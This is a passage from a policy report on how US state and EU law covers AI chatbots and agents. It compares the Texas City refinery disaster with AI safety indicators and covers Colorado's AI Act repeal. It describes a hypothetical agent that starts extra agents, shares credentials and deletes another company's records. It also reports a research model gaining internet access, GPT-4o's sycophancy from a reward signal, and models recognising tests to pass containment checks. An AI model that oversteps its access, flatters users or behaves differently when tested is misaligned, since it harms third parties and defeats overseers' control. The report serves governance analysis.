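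The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems that converse in ordinary language, give "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs", are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes this definition as slightly broader than New York's, since a chatbot need not remember its user or start emotional conversations to qualify. California exempts bots used only for certain purposes, including customer service, productivity and a business's operations.

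The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) resembles California's law but goes further. It drops the condition about social needs and narrows the exemption for business bots, so that the exemption doesn't cover a bot that both sustains a relationship and produces output "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". The governor signed the bill on 24 March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

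States have widened the definitions as they copied one another, but only to cover more kinds of conversation. None of the definitions mentions spending money, running code or using someone's account.

### Duties that need someone to talk to

The table compares the main duties in the three laws.

| Duty | California | New York | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the system isn't human | If a reasonable person would be misled | At the start of an interaction | At the start of an interaction |
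| Repeat the disclosure | Every three hours, for known minors | Every three hours | Every three hours, or hourly for minors |
| Refer suicidal users to crisis services | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent sexual content for minors | If the operator knows the user is a minor | No | If the operator knows, or the chatbot is aimed at minors |
| Avoid manipulating minors into staying | No | No | If the operator knows, or the chatbot is aimed at minors |
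| Check users' ages | No | No | No |

Nearly all of these duties depend on a person talking with the AI. An agent that works through the night has no ongoing conversation to interrupt with a reminder, and nobody is telling it about suicidal thoughts. An age check would not help much either, because it could confirm that the account's owner is an adult, but the people an agent harms may not have an account.

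Washington's list of manipulative techniques comes closest to regulating spending. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from asking minors for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". This covers only what the chatbot tells a minor, so it would not apply to an agent that bought the gift itself.

Legislators could reuse the structure of the self-harm rules, which would be a modest groundwork effect. In all three states, a company may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of self-harm. A law on agents could similarly forbid companies to offer an agent with payment credentials unless they had a protocol for detecting and stopping unauthorised transactions.

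### An agent that nobody was watching

Suppose a furniture importer does business in the EU and in all the states discussed here. It buys a general-purpose agent and tells it to cut the firm's computing costs. The agent can send the firm's email, pay its bills and manage its cloud servers. It starts four more agents and gives them the same credentials. One emails software suppliers to renegotiate contracts. Another pays two years in advance for cheaper servers. A third deletes a storage account that looks unused but holds a logistics company's shipping records, and the logistics company loses $2 million before anybody notices. Nobody ordered the deletion or was talking to the agent that carried it out.

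New York's companion law does not apply, because the agent asks no emotional questions and its maker sells it as a way to save money. California's law exempts the agent because it is used only in a business's operations. The agent comes closer to meeting Washington's definition if it remembers earlier sessions and writes in a warm, human-like style. But Washington's law defines a user as a natural person who interacts with the chatbot "for personal use", and the importer is a company using it for work.

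The answer could change if a family used the same agent as a household assistant that remembered birthdays and asked how everyone's day had been. Before SB 243 became law, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that its definition might cover virtual assistants. IAPP's *A view from DC* makes a similar point about companies that use chatbots or voice agents to build brand loyalty. If so, the assistant's operator would need a self-harm protocol and, at least in New York and Washington, regular reminders that the assistant wasn't human. The operator could follow all these rules and the assistant could still empty the family's bank account. California lets people sue for injuries caused by a violation of SB 243, but failing to give a reminder would not have caused this loss.

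Colorado's new statute on automated decisions, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), can apply to systems that don't converse with users. It covers technology that processes personal data and whose output materially influences a "consequential decision" about a consumer's education, job, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It does not apply to the importer's case, because deleting a company's storage account isn't a decision about a consumer.

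The statute would apply if one of the extra agents had gone through the importer's inbox and rejected job applicants from Colorado. The importer would have had to notify applicants before using the technology and explain any rejection within 30 days. Applicants could then ask for a person to reconsider, to the extent "commercially reasonable". But an importer that did not know its agent was screening applicants could hardly have notified them. The agent's maker would probably have no duties under the statute, since a developer's duties cover only uses that it intended, advertised or contracted for. Legislators wrote the statute for businesses that choose to automate a decision, and no business chose to do so in this example.

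The closest European counterpart to the chatbot laws is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence or negotiate contracts. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will deal with people must design the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely.

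In the example, the emails to software suppliers would have to state that an AI agent sent them on the importer's behalf, which would help anyone who later tried to trace the damage. But the guidelines exclude calls between agents whose output isn't meant to reach a person, so Article 50 wouldn't cover the first agent handing over its credentials, or the deletion itself. The guidelines do expect agents to identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, such as authorisation. This reminds the importer that it is dealing with AI, but doesn't require the agent to wait for approval.

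The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what Article 50 means. Still, the Commission could extend the duty to agents without new legislation because the article refers to systems that interact with people, which is more general than the American laws' references to relationships.

### Rules for high-risk systems and frontier models

The AI Act's high-risk rules demand much more, including logs, human oversight and risk management, but they won't apply before December 2027. Whether they will cover the importer's agent depends mainly on how its provider describes it. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues summarise, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses such as hiring. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if other materials suggest such uses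 are feasible. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

If the provider had sold the agent as suitable for almost any office task, it would probably count as high-risk. Its logs might then show which agent deleted the records, and someone at the importer would have been able to stop it. The high-risk rules would probably not apply if the provider had credibly restricted the agent to managing cloud servers, even though it could delete the same files. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of a system's intended purpose.

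The draft also treats several AI systems as one if each system's output influences decisions, for example when agents feed data to a decision-making system. This should stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a hiring tool into small parts. The provider is harder to identify when an agent has put the parts together by itself.

Even when the high-risk rules apply, some of them suit agents poorly. The rules require an appropriate level of accuracy, which inspectors can measure for a credit-scoring model by checking its predictions against whether borrowers repaid. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that no single answer is correct for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. They find the robustness requirement more useful because it covers errors that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems, but they think it will be difficult to meet in practice.

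Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, arguing that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace as it accumulates memories and adapts to feedback. On this reading, the Act would keep such an agent out of recruitment, a high-risk use, but let a company use it to run its servers.

The rules for general-purpose models apply to the developer of the model inside the agent. If the model counts as posing systemic risk, its developer must assess the risk of loss of control before anyone builds an agent on it. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under the Code of Practice, developers must test models with tools attached and consider whether they might collude with other AI systems. These tests should show whether a model tends to start other agents and share its credentials with them, but they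 can't stop an importer from giving an agent far more access than it needs.

New York's frontier law doesn't depend on a conversation either. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, covers a frontier model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", but the harm must be very large. The $2 million in damage at the logistics company is a five-hundredth of the $1 billion threshold, and nobody died. If agents built on the same model made the same mistake at 1,000 companies that weekend, the damage would reach $2 billion. But the law counts only the damage from a single incident, so lawyers could argue about whether this was one incident or 1,000.

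The deletion thus falls outside the chatbot and decision laws, which address smaller harms to individuals, and the frontier law, which addresses larger disasters. A developer's tests for systemic risk might have revealed the tendency behind it, but among the rules for deployed systems, only the EU's high-risk regime would address it directly, and only from December 2027.

### Official guidance on agents

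European officials have mostly tried to apply existing law to agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate legal category, and that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are "sufficient to cover" them. It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers whether to designate it a systemic-risk model.

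The Commission calls these views preliminary. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that they raised doubts about whether agents always qualify as AI systems under the Act. The AI Office has also sought contractors to help it evaluate the safety and security of agents, which suggests it still lacks some of the expertise it needs.

Nannini and colleagues divide agents into nine categories and list the laws that each kind of action triggers. Most agents share the same basic design, so their legal treatment depends on the field they work in, what external actions they take and whose rights they affect. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk and faces the full set of requirements. One that writes, tests and deploys code on a company's servers faces mainly transparency rules and, for some products, the EU's cybersecurity law,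 yet it is much better able to start copies of itself or damage other systems.

This is a sign that the law's structure crowds out the governance of catastrophic risks, because the strictest duties for AI systems are still tied to a list of uses that had already harmed people. The systemic-risk rules partly compensate, but they bind the model's developer, not the company that gives an agent its credentials.

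Technical standards could reduce the gap for high-risk agents. The European standards bodies are turning the Act's broad requirements into specifications engineers can follow, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. One of the main questions is where to enforce limits on an agent's access. A developer can instruct a model never to delete files, but the model may misinterpret the instruction or an attacker may persuade the model to ignore it. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing the limits outside the model, in ordinary software that blocks the request whatever the model writes. In the importer's case, a cloud account that denied the agent permission to delete storage would have saved the records.

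The standards may still fall short. Nannini and colleagues report that The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, concluded that they "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Security researchers have since catalogued many attacks on agents, but too late for the working drafts of the cybersecurity standard to reflect them. Nannini and colleagues advise companies to start with a full inventory of what an agent can do, which systems it connects to and whom it could affect. A regulator that required such inventories would learn more about the importer's agent than any chatbot law requires the agent's maker to disclose.

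Other governments have relied on voluntary guidance. Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends limiting in advance which tools and data agents can access, and making specific people accountable for the agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026.

Such guidance assumes that organisations can supervise an agent roughly as they would an employee. Noam Kolt, who co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, questioned that assumption in an earlier article, *Governing AI Agents*. People usually control those who act for them through incentives, monitoring and punishment. Kolt argued that these methods may work badly on AI systems that act very fast, in great numbers and for reasons that are hard to interpret.

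### What general law can and cannot do

The gaps would matter less if older laws filled them. Courts have long held businesses liable for damage they cause carelessly, whether or not a machine held a conversation. Legislators also took care not to weaken these laws. SB 243's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws. Colorado's statute preserves product liability law, and under it, using automated technology in a decision doesn't "excuse, justify, or provide a defense to any obligation or liability". California's AB 316 prevents defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The laws on present harms may give legislators a false sense of having dealt with AI, but those laws haven't taken away remedies that the victims of agents already had.

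In the importer's case, the logistics company could sue for breach of contract or negligence, and would have a reasonable chance of winning if the importer gave the agent unrestricted access and left it unattended. A claim against the companies that supplied the model and the agent might be harder to win. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software providers have sometimes shifted responsibility for managing risks onto their users.

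Consumer law would help little, because the victim is a business. Computer misuse laws also fit poorly, since they generally punish people who knowingly gain access without permission. The importer willingly gave its credentials to the agent, and no person intended the deletion. If the agent had broken into a stranger's server, the access would clearly have been unauthorised, but prosecutors would still have to find somebody who meant it to happen.

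Liability works less well as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets runs an agent that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, but the most the firm can expect to pay is one thousandth of its assets:

0.001 × $5 million = $5,000

The firm therefore has little financial reason to spend $50,000 on precautions, even if they would eliminate the danger. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance could reduce it, but insurers would need to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened.

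A liability claim also requires an injury that somebody has noticed and can trace. The logistics company would have to show which agent deleted its records and why, and the evidence might be in logs that belong to the agent's maker, if those logs exist. Regulators might not hear about the case, so other companies could keep using the same agent with the same permissions. And if one of the four extra agents were still running on the servers it had paid for, an award of damages would not help anyone find it or switch it off.

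## Can a good record on everyday harms hide a growing risk of catastrophe?

Companies and regulators tend to judge safety by everyday injuries because these happen often enough to count, while disasters are rare. The best-documented failure of this approach comes from oil refining.

### The explosion at Texas City

On the morning of 23 March 2005, after a month of maintenance, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit that made ingredients for petrol. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes what happened that day. The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated light liquids from heavy ones. Operators pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the written procedure.

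The tower's gauge could measure the liquid level only near the bottom. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid had reached 158 feet, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet, and it had shown the level falling while the tower filled. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The refinery had started the unit despite earlier reports that the gauge and two other instruments were faulty. The operators were probably exhausted after at least 29 straight days of 12-hour shifts.

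The liquid overflowed into a pipe, and its weight forced open three relief valves. These emptied into a drum with a tall open stack. The drum was a 1950s design, and nobody had ever connected it to a flare, which would have burned the fuel off safely. Fuel shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour near the ground. The engine of an idling pickup truck probably ignited it. BP had placed temporary office trailers as close as 121 feet from the drum, and all 15 people who died were contractors working in or near them. The explosion and fires injured another 180 people, and 43,000 had to stay indoors.

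There had been plenty of warning signs at the tower. During the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups. Those startups did not end in disaster, and operators did not report the high levels.

### How injury rates came to stand for safety

Personal safety means preventing common injuries to individuals, such as falls and vehicle accidents, while process safety means preventing rare failures of a whole hazardous system, such as fires, explosions and toxic releases. The usual measure of personal safety is the number of injuries per 100 workers that employers must record under federal rules. Texas City's rate was a third of the industry average. Deaths barely affected the rate, because the official version leaves them out and BP's own version counted a death the same as an injury. A contractor died in a fall at the site in May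 2004, and two more workers died that September. In July, between these deaths, the site's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business.

Meanwhile, leaks of liquid or gas from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP recorded these leaks but did not use them to manage the site. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about explosions. On 17 March, six days before the disaster, the head of the site told supervisors that its safety performance that year "may be the best ever".

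According to the CSB, a BP vice-president said senior managers had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved.

On the CSB's recommendation, BP appointed an independent panel, chaired by the former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The Baker Panel's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007)) found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to monitor process safety. A panel member, Frank Bowman, told Congress that this had created "a false sense of confidence" (Bowman (2007), in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman*). He added that head office had ordered so many well-meant initiatives that they overloaded refinery staff and may have undermined process safety. Three months after the explosion, BP prepared a paper on its "Safety Story" that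 still gave injury and death rates but no figures on process safety.

The Panel did not think BP was unusual. It found the industry's overreliance on injury rates unsurprising, because federal rules required companies to record injuries but not signs of process danger. In this case, companies came to treat the data required by a law on everyday harms as a measure of safety in general.

Pay strengthened BP's focus on injury rates. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) describes a bonus scheme that covered most of the site's workers. Half of the bonus depended on cutting costs and only a tenth on safety, which BP measured by recordable injuries alone. Even that small share seems to have affected behaviour, and Hopkins suggests that a bonus works partly as praise. In 2004 the injury rate improved so much that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce, despite three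 deaths that year.

Until 2003, the bonus formula included how many of the tasks from process safety reviews the site had completed. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible for process safety linked the fall to the removal of this measure from the formula. Budget cuts over the same period could also have contributed.

### The regulator's priorities

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made a similar mistake. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. OSHA noted afterwards that petrochemical companies had fewer accidents than other manufacturers by the usual measures, and it promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing where to inspect. In 1992 it introduced a process safety standard, which it planned to enforce through long, specialised inspections.

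During the 1990s, OSHA began collecting injury figures for individual workplaces, and the CSB thinks this probably led the agency to give injury rates more weight in choosing which sites to inspect. Between 1995 and the Texas City explosion, federal OSHA carried out only nine planned specialised inspections, none at a refinery. An OSHA official said the country's only fully trained and experienced team had three or four inspectors. In Britain, specialists inspected each of the nine refineries every year.

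The CSB concluded that OSHA's focus on workplaces with high injury rates, though important, had reduced its attention to catastrophic accidents. This is crowding out within an agency, and it happened even though a process safety law already existed.

Spending cuts, though, did more than the focus on injury rates to make the refinery dangerous. Its capital spending fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and Amoco owned it for most of that time. BP then demanded further cuts. The equipment would probably have deteriorated even without a target for injuries, but the good injury record removed a reason for executives and inspectors to step in.

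### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that fewer small accidents mean fewer large ones goes back to a 1931 book by H. W. Heinrich, *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich's triangle has one major injury at the top, 29 minor ones below it and, at the base, 300 accidents that hurt nobody. According to *EHS worldwide horizons preventing death on the job*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, nobody has scientifically validated those numbers, but safety managers have long found the idea plausible.

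People have concluded from the triangle that small accidents predict large ones and have the same causes. Hopkins cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who argued that many commentators misread the triangle by treating minor accidents as precursors of major ones. A ratio between two kinds of accident does not show that preventing one prevents the other. Better gloves at a refinery will reduce cuts to workers' hands but will not make its towers less likely to overfill.

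Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*, tested the idea on US facilities that store dangerous chemicals. They matched 1,086 facilities' injury reports to OSHA with the accidents each had reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1996 to 2000. They looked separately at chemical accidents that injured someone and at those that caused a death, an evacuation, an order to stay indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage.

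A fair test of the triangle has to compare facilities with similar hazards, because poultry plants injure many workers and store few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants do the reverse. When all facilities were compared together, the triangle seemed to be reversed, since those that had had one of the more damaging accidents reported 2.62 everyday injuries a year per 100 workers, compared with 3.46 at the rest.

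Elliott and colleagues therefore gave each facility a hazard score. For every regulated chemical, they divided the largest amount on site by the amount that triggers federal reporting, took the logarithm to base 2, and added up the results. A plant that held one chemical at four times its threshold and another at twice its threshold would score:

log₂(4) + log₂(2) = 2 + 1 = 3

After the researchers adjusted for this score, everyday injuries had no statistically significant relationship with either kind of chemical accident. Facilities with more than ten injuries a year per 100 workers seemed somewhat more likely to have a chemical accident that hurt people, but this could have been chance (p = 0.14). The results were similar when the researchers looked at food processors and chemical manufacturers separately.

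The study could have missed a modest effect, because only 95 of the facilities had had a chemical accident with injuries and only 53 had had one of the more damaging kind. Still, Elliott and colleagues found no support for treating a low injury rate as a sign that major accidents are unlikely, and only slight support for treating a high one as a warning. A company that cannot prevent falls may well be careless about explosions too, but a regulator can't assume that a company that prevents falls will also prevent explosions.

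Mining has provided better evidence for the triangle. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) used federal data on American mines and found that less severe incidents at a mine could predict deaths there in a later year, though with significant caveats. One concerns how researchers define severity. ISHN's *The safety triangle*, an interview about an earlier study of more than 25,000 workplaces, reports that injuries causing fewer lost workdays were weaker predictors of deaths. That pattern disappeared when the researchers used the mine regulator's categories of severity. They had not yet established whether minor injuries and deaths had common causes.

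These results do not necessarily conflict. Many deaths in mines come from the same hazards as lesser injuries, such as moving machinery and falling rock, so it makes sense that those injuries predict deaths. A chemical explosion, by contrast, has little in common with a sprained ankle. Small accidents are probably useful warnings when they are smaller versions of the disaster, but much less useful when they only happen in the same place.

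### What replaced injury rates

The Baker Panel recommended that companies use both lagging and leading indicators of process safety. Lagging indicators count failures that have already happened, such as leaks, while leading indicators, such as the number of overdue safety inspections, measure whether precautions are in place. Overdue inspections at Texas City fell from 1,788 in 2004 to 133 in 2005, so managers could reduce the backlog quickly once they gave it priority.

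Hopkins thinks the distinction between leading and lagging indicators matters much less than measuring the right hazard. BP's injury rate was misleading because it measured personal safety, and a leading indicator of personal safety, such as attendance at a ladder safety course, would have been misleading too. He points out that nobody would judge an airline's risk of a crash by how often its baggage handlers and other staff miss work through injury.

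He adds that an indicator needs events that happen often enough to form a rate. Suppose one plant has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and another has a 0.1% chance. Their chances of getting through ten years without one are:

0.99^10 ≈ 90% and 0.999^10 ≈ 99%

A decade without a disaster is very little evidence of which of two plants is ten times as dangerous as the other, but several hundred leaks a year are enough to show a trend.

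The American Petroleum Institute put many of these ideas into a standard, Recommended Practice 754. According to CCPS (2014), an industry body for chemical process safety, the new measures focus on escapes of material or energy and on whether particular safety activities work. The standard sorts them into four tiers. Companies can use the top two to compare themselves publicly, while the lower two mainly help managers at each site.

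| Tier | What it counts | An example from a refinery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes with serious consequences | A fuel release that causes a deadly explosion |
| 2 | Escapes with lesser consequences | A smaller leak that workers contain |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | Liquid rises above a tower's safe limit |
| 4 | Performance of safety work | Inspections are overdue |

The tiers look like Heinrich's triangle, but every tier covers the same hazard. Overfilling of the tower at Texas City would have appeared in tier 3 many times before it appeared in tier 1.

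Johnson reported in *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* that five years after the Texas City explosion, trade associations were still citing low injury rates as evidence that refineries had become safer. OSHA had stepped up its process safety inspections of refineries in 2007 and found many failures to identify and correct faulty equipment. Better indicators didn't end fatal accidents. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects Texas City with a later fatal fire in Toledo, Ohio, at one of the five refineries the Baker Panel had examined. The Panel had criticised the number of leaks there, but so long before the fire that its figures hardly count as a prediction.

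Indicators also fail when they are designed for a different danger. After BP's Macondo oil well blew out in 2010, Hopkins wrote in *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling* that work on process safety indicators had not yet focused on blowouts. A drilling company could have counted leaks carefully and still learned little about how likely it was to lose control of a well.

Any indicator can also become a target. Hopkins warns that if managers earn a bonus for the number of people they train, they can shorten the course to train more people, and might do so in good conscience. He considers equipment failure rates safer to reward because hiding a failure takes dishonesty.

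### What to count in AI

AI's closest equivalent to an injury rate is the number of complaints, lawsuits and reported incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, draws largely on news reports to collect cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm. It is useful for finding examples and recurring problems, but its totals depend on what journalists choose to cover and how many people use AI. If the number of users doubled and harmful incidents rose by half, the total would look worse even though the risk to each user had fallen by a quarter.

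Even a perfect count of everyday harms would not remove the Texas City problem. A developer could make its chatbot much safer for teenagers and halve the complaints it receives, while a model it is training in private, which has no users to complain about it, becomes harder to contain.

OpenAI reported such a sign in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company said it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The event was comparable to a refinery leak that does not catch fire. No customer was hurt, so a count of user harms would not have included it.

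In response, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, continually tests the containment with its strongest models, and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A developer with these safeguards could track how often the tests find a gap, how long engineers take to close it, and how often the halt order works in time. A regulator could ask for the same figures.

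These numbers would need careful interpretation. If a developer reports three escapes one year and nine the next, its control may have worsened or its detection may have improved. Patrick Yorio, who also worked on the mining research, found that reports of near misses increased after fatal accidents, possibly because a death makes people more willing to report. Punishing companies for every report would make them less willing. In its 2005 plan for Texas City, BP recognised that the site was not reporting all incidents because people feared the consequences.

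### How far the comparison holds

The case against using everyday harms to measure catastrophic risk depends on the two having different causes. Sprained ankles and major accidents at a refinery mostly do have different causes, but the same training process produces an AI model's minor faults and its dangerous ones. Present AI harms may therefore be a better indicator of catastrophic risk than sprained ankles are at a refinery.

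An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best example. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. This was a present harm, particularly for people in distress, and also a failure to control what training produced. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Many researchers expect a far more capable model to go wrong in the same way, when training meant to improve it has effects its developer did not intend.

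The way OpenAI missed the problem also resembles Texas City. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release because the results were good. At Texas City, refinery workers had expressed similar unease to consultants while the injury rate was improving.

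A regulator that investigated the update as a consumer harm would have learned how reward signals interact and how a developer decides whether to release a model. Both would help it assess catastrophic risks. This supports Brauner and Chan's 2023 argument that present harms and extinction risk have common roots, and it is a plausible way for the groundwork effect to occur.

Even when everyday and catastrophic harms share a cause, fixing one may not fix the other. OpenAI could train a model not to flatter people without reducing its tendency to pursue other unintended goals. Some catastrophic risks also don't come from failures of training. A model that follows instructions perfectly could still help a terrorist who steals it.

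AI developers also know less about their hazards than refinery engineers do. Engineers understand how fuel leaks, spreads and ignites, so they know that a leak is a precursor to an explosion. Nobody has a comparably reliable account of how a model's small failures lead to a catastrophe. Elliott and colleagues could score a plant's hazard from the chemicals it stored, but the computing used to train a model is a much cruder guide to what it can do. A developer that tracks the wrong precursors could miss a growing risk of catastrophe, just as a drilling company could miss the risk of a blowout by counting only leaks.

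Unlike the tower, an AI model may also behave differently because someone is inspecting it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might pass a containment test because it recognises the test. A falling failure rate would then be hard to interpret, even if the developer were measuring exactly the right thing.

The hazard itself also grows faster. Texas City held roughly the same kinds of fuel from one year to the next, so a fall in leaks would have meant a fall in risk. With AI, the damage that each failure could do may increase as models improve. If failures of control became half as common over a year while the likely damage from each one tripled, the expected damage would be:

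0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was

The record would be improving and the danger would still have risen by half.

Current laws already produce some figures that people could misread. A fall in the crisis referrals that companies report under SB 243 might mean that fewer users were in danger, or that chatbots were missing more of the users who were. Such figures would harm frontier governance only if officials took them as evidence that AI is safe in general. Frontier laws reduce that danger by requiring separate reports of critical safety incidents.

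An agency could still repeat OSHA's mistake by choosing which AI companies to inspect based on the number of consumer complaints. It would then spend its time on popular chatbot apps and might never visit a laboratory that was training a far more capable model but had no customers yet.

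## When harm-based rules provoke a backlash, do frontier rules fall with them?

Rules on present harms could weaken frontier governance even if they took no time or staff away from it. Businesses that resent rules on hiring software, for example, might persuade politicians that AI regulation in general is a mistake. In 2026, Colorado and the EU both cut back or postponed duties on hiring, lending and similar uses of AI. The EU is the better test because a single package of amendments dealt with both kinds of rule. Colorado had no frontier law to repeal, so any damage to frontier rules would have to appear elsewhere.

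### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024, SB 24-205, was the first broad American law on high-risk AI systems. It covered systems that helped decide who got a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. Deployers also had to run risk management programmes, review their systems every year, tell people when AI was helping to make decisions about them, and let them appeal, as The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reported. The House passed the bill by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7.

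Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill but urged industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). In a joint letter, AFSA (2024), which represents consumer lenders, and other trade associations warned that without major amendments the law would make Colorado "an outlier".

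Legislators could not agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, so Polis called a special session that August. Simon, in *Colorado’s AI Act*, counted four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists. By then Polis was also worried about what the law would cost state and local governments (Akin, *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205*, 2025). After six days, legislators had agreed only to move the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

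On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. It argued that the law would force developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech (Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026)). The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April, in the first federal challenge to a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 order. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

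Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and a federal magistrate judge approved the arrangement on 27 April. Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. The replacement delayed the start date a second time, to 1 January 2027, so the 2024 Act never took effect.

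The lawsuit probably affected how quickly the law was repealed more than whether it was repealed. Polis had wanted changes since 2024 and had set up a working group to propose them, and legislators had to act before 30 June or let the old law take effect. Still, National Law Review attributes the replacement partly to pressure from the Trump administration.

| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
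|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI | Yes | No |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Assess a system's impact | Yes | No |
| Report to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Give deployers documentation about the system | Yes | Yes |
| Tell people that AI is helping to decide | Yes | Yes |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
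| Let people correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Let people ask for a human to reconsider | Yes | Yes, where commercially reasonable |

### The arguments over the repeal

Businesses objected that the 2024 Act was complicated and exposed them to liability for outcomes they could not easily control. An employer that buys hiring software usually cannot inspect the model inside, but the Act would have required it to have a programme for managing the model's risks. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Polis also called the Act a "complex compliance regime".

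Business groups are not satisfied with the replacement either. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and that promise would not bind later enforcement decisions.

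Critics of the repeal think it removed the most useful parts of the law. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC objects to the loss of the duty of care and the impact assessments. It also complains that many industries likely to use the technology are exempt, and that people cannot sue companies for breaking the new rules.

Losing the impact assessments matters because bias is hard to see in a single case. A rejected applicant who receives an explanation learns about only one decision. Comparing hundreds of decisions could show that the software rejects older applicants more often, but the new law doesn't require anyone to compare them.

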